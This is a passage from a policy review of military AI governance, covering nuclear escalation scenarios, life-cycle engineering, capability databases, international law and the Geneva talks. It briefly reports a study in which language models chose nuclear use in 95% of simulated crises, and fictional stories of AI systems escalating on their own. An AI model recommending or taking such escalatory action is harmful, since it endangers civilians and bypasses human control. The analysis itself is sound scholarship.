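The power to override is hard to reconcile with the speed that makes these systems attractive. Raska expects future fire-control systems to carry out decisions in milliseconds, too fast for a commander to review each one. A commander can still set limits beforehand, such as an area the system may not fire into. Raska accepts that the fully AI-driven loop is still "largely academic and theoretical", so much of his account is a forecast.

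### From an accident to a nuclear strike

The danger grows when both sides in a crisis use such systems, because each reacts to what the other has just done. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, starts from the *stability-instability paradox*, the idea that nuclear weapons deter large wars while leaving room for small ones. He fears that AI could turn a small conflict into a nuclear one. His route has roughly six steps:

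1. Rivals put AI into their command and targeting systems, which cuts the time for decisions.
2. Something ambiguous happens, and a system without enough context classifies it as hostile.
3. The system recommends a countermeasure. Officers can't see the reasoning, and they either trust it too much or misunderstand it.
4. The other side's system treats the countermeasure as preparation for an attack and recommends one of its own.
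5. The exchange moves faster than diplomats can.
6. One side uses a nuclear weapon, perhaps as a demonstration to make the other stop.

Johnson illustrates this with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In the "2030 Flash War", a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's systems recommend sending drones and readying missile defences, Taiwan's coastal missile batteries deploy automatically, and within 48 hours there is "a limited nuclear exchange". Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country other than China appears in the story, so it is unclear who the exchange is with.

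The other story, "Operation Island Freedom", is more coherent. During a Chinese invasion, the AI system on an American ship mistakes a reconnaissance swarm for an attack and strikes first. China's systems recommend a nuclear demonstration, and the demonstration goes ahead before the operators understand what is happening. The story assumes that China would let software act on a nuclear recommendation. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is not a treaty, but it makes the assumption less likely to hold.

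The earlier steps are easier to believe, but it is hard to tell how much AI adds to them. Johnson cites a 2022 war game about Taiwan which found that escalation could spiral because each side unknowingly crossed the other's red lines, something that can happen without AI.

Johnson's safeguards address most of the steps that could lead to nuclear escalation. He calls for international safety standards, tests under extreme and adversarial conditions, and systems whose reasoning operators can follow. He also wants several people to have to confirm any high-stakes action. He argues that arms-control agreements should restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations, and that rivals should hold joint war games to learn how each other's systems behave. He doesn't explain why states that hide their military software would agree to the war games.

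Work from 2026 partly supports both Johnson and his critics. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time" in simulated crises. But the article argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has led people to neglect more realistic threats. A simulation that puts a model in charge is little evidence of whether any state would do so. The study's result matters more if leaders ask a model for advice, because that advice could anchor their own judgment.

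Johnson says little about benefits beyond efficiency and fewer human errors. Another benefit, which the Commission mentioned to the United Nations, is better early warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Better software might have recognised that sunlight on high clouds had caused the alarm, but software that passed it straight to an automatic response could have started a war. AI therefore makes false alarms less dangerous if it gives the officer another check, but more dangerous if it replaces the officer.

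Accurate AI could also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. If it let one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing them and be more willing to launch their missiles early. More testing and human oversight wouldn't remove that fear.

The Commission's final report proposed red lines on nuclear decision-making. If these kept AI out of launch decisions, they would block the last step in the escalation Johnson describes, but they would not prevent the American ship's mistaken strike.

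### Engineering for the whole life cycle

Johnson asks for rigorous testing but doesn't set out a procedure. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, take theirs from the way engineers manage other complex systems. An aircraft, they point out, depends on its designers, regulators, maintainers and pilots as well as its parts. They divide the life cycle into four stages:

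1. **Plan:** decide what the system is for, what it may not do, and what role the commander has.
2. **Design:** specify its functions and interfaces, and find out whether the rules for one part conflict with those for another.
3. **Develop:** build it, then test each part and the whole.
4. **Deploy:** bring it into service, maintain it, and check it again as software and data change.

At every stage the team checks the legal, regulatory and policy requirements, considers the people involved and their training, and assesses the risks. Somebody has to be responsible for each of the 12 tasks this creates across the stages and keep records, so that an investigator can later find out who accepted which risk.

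Their example is a command system that links drones, ground vehicles and crewed vehicles and proposes actions to a commander. If the commander doesn't decide, the system does nothing further. Testing during development includes the commander, because drones that work well separately can still overwhelm the person in charge of them all.

Assaad and Hepworth's example shows how their model would apply. They write that it demonstrates the model's effectiveness, but the system is imaginary and nothing in the example could have gone wrong. They also simplified an older framework of nine stages and five activities from the engineering association IEEE, and left out ethics as too broad and subjective. A team could therefore complete all 12 tasks without asking whether anyone should build the system. The model also has no separate stage for retiring a system, although an army may need to withdraw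 one whose data have become outdated.

The Commission gave the life-cycle idea prominence by titling its final report *Responsible by Design*. Assaad was one of the experts who reviewed the drafts, so she had a chance to shape the report directly. The work has continued since the Commission closed with *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, June 2026), which draws on law, engineering and the social sciences to examine how the life cycle is governed.

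### Assessing one capability at a time

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that whether a weapon is autonomous is the wrong question for diplomats to ask, because almost any weapon can have autonomous functions and some of these, such as route planning, concern few people. They propose that developers list a system's autonomous capabilities, identify the riskier ones, monitor how they interact, and record who makes decisions about them at each stage.

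They propose two databases for this. A public, international one would describe each capability in four categories: what it is, its uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developer of a particular system would keep a second, mostly confidential database with 11 categories. For the drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers, the entry for image matching might look like this:

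| Category | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Compares camera images with stored images of launchers |
| Intended use | Finding launchers in an area without civilians |
| Programming | Supervised machine learning |
| Risks | Matches a truck carrying pipes |
| Internal components | Camera, processor, matching software |
| External components | Image library, satellite navigation |
| Design and research | Most training images show desert, but the valley is wooded |
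| Procurement and manufacturing | The army buys a cheaper camera than the designers assumed |
| Testing | Try decoys, bad weather and jammed navigation |
| Human training | Operators learn which vehicles the software confuses |
| Tactical deployment | Check for civilians and update the images before launch |

The testing entry shows why interactions between components matter. A drone's matching software and navigation may each pass their own tests. But if jamming pushes the drone over the next valley, where a village keeps its pipe trucks, the software can mistake the trucks for targets and kill people, a danger neither test would have revealed.

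Conn and colleagues also consider facial recognition and ask what a 96% recognition rate would mean. The same question applies to the drone. Suppose it passes 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers, and the software classifies 96% of each kind correctly. It would identify nine or ten of the launchers but also mistake about 40 other vehicles for launchers, so roughly four in five matches would be wrong. A buyer who saw only the 96% figure would probably expect most matches to be right.

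The approach is useful for engineers, but it doesn't show that states can't regulate autonomous weapons as a class. The treaty against anti-personnel mines defines a class of weapons by function, since it covers mines set off by a person's presence or contact. States could likewise define autonomous weapons by their selection and attack of targets, and still use the databases for everything else.

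The public database would also depend on what states and companies chose to put in it. They would have good reason to leave out the most useful entries, because an enemy could learn how to hide from a drone by reading a list of the vehicles that confuse it.

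## International law, shared definitions and the gaps in governance

A public database of weapon capabilities would work only if states used the same terms for the same things. The experts on law and governance disagree over whether military AI needs new terms and rules or better use of existing ones. Yang and Kgomosotho start from existing law, and Kgomosotho thinks new terms can weaken it. Liivoja would accept new principles in an international agreement if its drafters explained how each one relates to the law. Soliman wants new binding rules, whereas Persi Paoli and Afina look to the contracts, manuals and orders that armed forces already use.

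### Matching the law to each use

Yang considers it impractical to apply international law to military AI as a whole. He sorts the law into eight branches, from the basic principles of the UN Charter to specialised fields such as the law of the sea, and asks which apply to each use of AI. His main examples are autonomous weapons and cyber operations.

For autonomous weapons, he goes through the stages of a war. Before a war, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether the review must cover later versions, software and training data. If an army changes the image library of its launcher-hunting drone every month, it may need a single review or twelve a year. The Arms Trade Treaty covers parts and components as well as whole weapons, but it is similarly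 unclear whether the drone's matching software counts as a part.

During the war, planners can restrict the drone's area, flight time and payload, and keep a radio link so that someone can override it. The drone may still not recognise that a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and the law protects both. After the war, the state may be responsible if its forces broke any rule, including the duty to review the weapon. Convicting an individual is harder, because a war crime normally requires that the accused knew the harm would follow or at least accepted the risk.

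Yang finds four problems with AI in cyber operations. Attackers can use AI to imitate another group's behaviour and forge traces in the code, which makes it harder to prove who they are. Lawyers often tie the UN Charter's ban on force to physical damage, so an attack that shuts down a power grid without breaking anything may not count as force or justify self-defence. One state's software may run on another's hardware and escalate an attack by itself, which leaves it unclear who is responsible. Countries with weak defences also become more exposed to powerful states.

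Only some of this is new. An attacker can shut down a power grid with or without AI, and the last problem has more to do with unequal power than with law. Yang likewise concludes that many of the legal challenges are traditional. It is harder to see why he calls autonomous weapons and cyber operations the two pillars of the subject but gives only one paragraph to decision-support software such as Maven, which armed forces already use widely.

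### What the principles add

Liivoja compares seven sets of principles for military AI. The United States, Britain, Singapore and NATO each produced one. The others are a US-sponsored political declaration, the Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, and the guiding principles of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. None is legally binding. But the UN group has considered including some of them in an agreement that might be binding, so it matters which ones merely restate existing law.

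| Principle | Existing law | What the principle adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and harm mitigation | Attackers must take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm. | It covers other unwanted effects, including those outside attacks. |
| Explainability and traceability | Users need no set level of technical knowledge, but they must understand a weapon's effects well enough to protect civilians. | Others can audit the data, methods and design. |
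| Reliability | No rule demands it expressly, but operators must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. | Developers define the system's uses and test it across its life cycle. |
| Governability | No rule matches it directly, but a weapon whose effects nobody can limit may be unlawful. | Users can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. |
| Human-centricity | States must assess the kinds of harm that the law seeks to prevent. | They also assess subtler effects, such as deskilling. |

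Liivoja points out that a system prone to friendly fire breaks no rule of humanitarian law but clearly fails the test of governability.

All seven documents touch on responsibility, but it is easier to agree that people must remain responsible than to say which people and under which legal test, and the principles specify neither. Liivoja also doubts that anyone can write a rule on human control that is both specific and valid for every system. The best general statement may be that people must exercise as much control and judgment as they need to comply with the law. This is correct, but an officer deciding whether to launch the drone still has to work out how much control and judgment the law requires.

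Liivoja therefore advises drafters to explain each principle instead of listing labels, and to state whether it interprets the law, helps people comply with it or goes beyond it. They should also discuss predictability. None of the seven sets makes it a separate principle, although the ICRC has proposed it as a way to distinguish acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. The omission is surprising because much of Boulanin's and Cummings's concern about generative AI is about whether anyone can predict its errors.

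### When a new word weakens an old rule

Kgomosotho fears that vague new terms will replace binding obligations without states agreeing to the change. He compares them to the language of counterterrorism after 2001, when governments used phrases that states still dispute, such as "signature strikes" and "expanded imminence," to fit new practices into old law.

One term Kgomosotho criticizes is "bias mitigation". Human rights law prohibits discrimination and requires states to eliminate it, while a policy of mitigation requires only an effort to reduce it. Suppose recognition software wrongly marks men of one ethnic group as fighters four times as often as other men, and its developer reduces this to twice as often. The developer has mitigated the bias, but these men still face a greater risk of being killed. Kgomosotho is right that mitigation doesn't prove compliance. Engineers can still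 use the word to describe their work, as long as lawyers don't mistake it for the legal standard.

Kgomosotho's case against the term "unintended engagements" is weaker. The Pentagon uses it in its directive on autonomous weapons for force against people or objects that commanders and operators didn't mean to target, and asks developers to minimise such engagements. Kgomosotho replies that nearly all such attacks are indiscriminate, and that the law forbids indiscriminate attacks outright. But an indiscriminate attack is one that the attacker doesn't or can't direct at a specific military target, or whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. If a drone that reliably finds launchers once hits a pipe truck by mistake, the attack isn't necessarily indiscriminate. Article 57 of the same protocol, which Liivoja cites, also requires attackers to try to avoid incidental harm to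 civilians and "in any event" to minimise it, so the law itself includes a duty to reduce harm.

Kgomosotho has a better answer to people who compare these errors to ordinary mistakes in war. The law may excuse a commander who made a reasonable mistake in good faith after taking all feasible precautions. Software cannot act in good faith, so a low error rate cannot replace that test. A court would still have to ask whether the people who relied on the software acted reasonably.

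### The commander of a machine

The word "commander" has a precise role in criminal law. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a superior is guilty if three conditions hold:

1. The superior had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime.
2. The superior knew about the crime or should have known.
3. The superior failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

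Suppose an officer launches the drone over the valley and it kills the driver of a pipe truck. If prosecutors treat the officer as the drone's commander, they must show that the drone committed a crime. A drone can't commit one because it has no intent, and nobody can punish it. Without a guilty subordinate, the officer could go free. Kgomosotho would have the court treat the drone as a weapon and the launch as the officer's own act. This is *individual criminal responsibility*, and it could also apply to a programmer or anyone else whose decisions led to the death.

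Yang's solution has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. Under command responsibility, it can be enough that the superior should have known. For the officer's own act, prosecutors normally have to meet the stricter test that Yang describes and prove knowledge or acceptance of the risk. An officer who carelessly skipped the test reports might therefore escape conviction. States that want to punish such carelessness as an international crime would probably need a new offence.

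The problem also concerns fewer people than it seems, because a colonel whose soldiers operate drones still commands those soldiers and can be held responsible for crimes they commit with the drones.

Kgomosotho objects even to the term "responsible AI", although he accepts that it doesn't conflict with the law. He thinks it divides states into responsible and irresponsible ones and lets companies and governments claim compliance without meeting a legal standard. He contrasts it with Article 36, whose obligations he calls clear and unambiguous, though Yang's open questions about software and training data show that they are less clear than he claims.

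He also blames powerful states for the new vocabulary. The American and British principles do describe bias in this way, but one of his main examples from the UN talks is a working paper by ten states, including Costa Rica, Panama and Uruguay. These states may have borrowed the wording from stronger countries, as he would expect, or simply found it useful.

### Defining terms or dropping them

According to HCSS's summary of the note by Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez, clear definitions and a structured taxonomy would help people understand what AI can and can't do, and help different organisations communicate and work together. The UN expert group could benefit from clearer terms. Liivoja counts seven different expressions for the weapons in its eleven guiding principles, including weapon systems based on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

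A possible starting point for shared definitions is a standard from the engineering association IEEE that sets out a common vocabulary for ethically driven robots and automated systems. Brazil has promoted the standard at the UN talks, according to *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025).

Precision alone, however, wouldn't satisfy Kgomosotho. He objects to what the Pentagon's definition of "unintended engagements" covers, even though the definition is fairly long. If engineers wrote a taxonomy, lawyers would need to check each term against the treaties.

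Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, want people to avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible. They survey military systems that range from autonomous weapons to GAMECHANGER, a tool that helps Pentagon staff search the department's own policies. A serious objection to the weapons may not apply to the search tool. They recommend naming the specific technology, such as large language models or computer vision, and what each system is used for.

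The advice about uses is sound and close to Yang's method. Sorting by technique works less well. MetaConstellation, made by the software company Palantir, uses computer vision on images and language processing on text, so it would belong in two categories. Rules written for particular techniques could also go out of date quickly. If states agree that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons, the rule should hold for any kind of software.

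### Governing through manuals and contracts

Persi Paoli and Afina distinguish *hard law*, formal rules with legal force, from *soft law*, guidelines and procedures that shape behaviour without strict legal obligation or enforcement. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the procedures inside defence ministries and armed forces, which they call *tactical governance*, though the term does not refer to battlefield tactics. They focus on these procedures because new treaties are hard to negotiate now and existing law needs to be translated into instructions that soldiers can follow.

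| Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Ethical principles remain slogans. | A board of ethicists, lawyers and officers reviews projects at the concept stage. |
| Developers lack incentives to make systems safe and explainable. | Ministries offer prizes and funding, and put testing and transparency requirements in contracts. |
| Doctrine and operating procedures don't cover AI. | Armed forces revise them, with checks before each mission and steps for manual override. |
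| Investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened. | Systems keep audit trails, and operations rooms log every order about their use. |
| It may be unclear who can authorise an attack. | Rules of engagement specify human confirmation, areas, time limits and the rank that may grant exceptions. |
| Users trust the software too much or too little. | Training and exercises teach its limits. |
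| Obsolete systems reach other armies with old data and flaws. | The seller vets, retests and retrains them first. |

A government can adopt most of these measures without waiting for its rivals. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute where Boulanin works, likewise describes procurement as a way for states to carry out policy commitments and legal obligations.

Contracts limit what an army does only if somebody insists on the limits. Persi Paoli and Afina imagine a ministry that demands safeguards from companies, but in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company asked for restrictions and the Pentagon refused them. Internal rules are also easy to change, and armed forces keep many of them secret. Persi Paoli and Afina acknowledge that the strength of these rules varies between countries and that states harmonise them only where this brings a military advantage. They suggest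 publishing unclassified summaries of doctrine, but an outsider couldn't tell from a summary whether soldiers follow the doctrine.

They also claim that armed forces already have the structure they need to avoid an accountability gap, because every use of force depends on authority that someone delegated. This helps an investigator find out who approved the drone's launch, but it doesn't solve Yang's problem of proving what that person knew. Their example of good internal rules is the Pentagon directive that Kgomosotho criticizes, which they praise for requiring realistic testing and systems that staff can audit. Both views can be right, since a directive can improve testing and still describe unlawful attacks too mildly.

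### Who takes part

In their other note, Afina and Persi Paoli consider how technical the rules should be. Diplomats who stay with general principles leave engineers unsure what to build, but many delegations lack the experts to negotiate the details. Some send only a Geneva-based diplomat who also covers several other subjects. Experts from poorer countries need visas and travel money, and organisations that wanted to comment under UN resolution 79/239 had to write in English. It's often unclear whether anyone uses their comments.

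The Expert Policy Notes include a proposal to divide the governance of military AI among international, regional and national levels, with much of the detail in national strategies and military procedures. The proposal also draws on civilian AI. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to name authorities with defined tasks, and a government could likewise put one body in charge of overseeing military AI. Technical standards could turn principles into specifications. A joint research laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, could work on disaster relief and the protection of civilians, where states have fewer secrets to guard.

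The Expert Policy Notes call for more money and training but don't specify who should provide them. They also raise the question of how to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, without proposing an answer.

Soliman's main argument is that the United States and China dominate the discussion, although many of the weapons will be used in the Global South. He wants dedicated working groups for Global South countries and for "middle powers" such as Turkey, India and South Korea. His many other proposals include hotlines, joint tests of AI systems, enforceable commitments in place of voluntary ones, and funding such as AI grants administered by the UN and regional development banks.

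The interests of these two groups can conflict. According to Soliman, Turkey exported $7.1 billion worth of defence equipment in 2024, and the maker of its best-known drone accounted for $1.8 billion of that. Turkey has reason to resist limits that a country in the Sahel, where foreign drones already operate, might welcome. Wider participation would make rules more legitimate and better informed, but Soliman doesn't show that it would make binding rules easier to agree on, and in a forum that works by consensus it could make them harder to agree on.

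Okeowo finds a gap at the start of the supply chain. The UN resolution's list of life-cycle stages, which Persi Paoli and Afina adopt, begins with "pre-design" and so omits the mining and personal data collection in Africa that supply military AI. Humanitarian law also does not cover a cobalt mine in a country at peace, so Okeowo turns to human rights law. The tools in the table above would apply to the mine only if a ministry wrote conditions about raw materials into its contracts.

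### From the final report to the Geneva decision

Some of these proposals reappear in the Commission's final report. Soliman suggested pledges to keep AI out of uses such as nuclear command and control, and the report's foreword lists red lines on nuclear decision-making. But some commissioners and experts already favoured a nuclear red line when the Commission wrote to the UN that spring. Like Persi Paoli and Afina, the Commission also treats the life cycle as central. The Commission thanks Kgomosotho in the report for his insights at an expert meeting in Edinburgh, but it kept the word "responsible" in the title.

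Governments had mostly chosen voluntary commitments before the notes appeared. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 61 countries endorsed the non-binding Blueprint for Action. That December, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on AI in the military context, according to UNIDIR (2025). The third REAIM summit followed in February 2026, after regional consultations that Afina wrote up for UNIDIR. At UN discussions on military AI in Geneva that June, Bode warned participants about control that is only nominal.

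The largest step came on 21 November 2026, when governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

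There is no evidence that the notes led to this decision. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons under the same convention since 2014. The outcome partly supports Persi Paoli and Afina's view that treaties are hard to negotiate now, since governments could agree to write rules only by postponing the question of whether the rules would be legally binding.

An unexplained term such as "reliability" in a binding text could leave states arguing over what they had promised, which is the confusion Liivoja wants drafters to prevent. Kgomosotho fears that a promise to "minimise" wrongful attacks in a voluntary text could give governments a milder standard to cite than the law they already have to obey. Whether binding or voluntary, rules confined to autonomous weapons would cover a drone that picks its own target but not software that marks a truck for an officer to approve.
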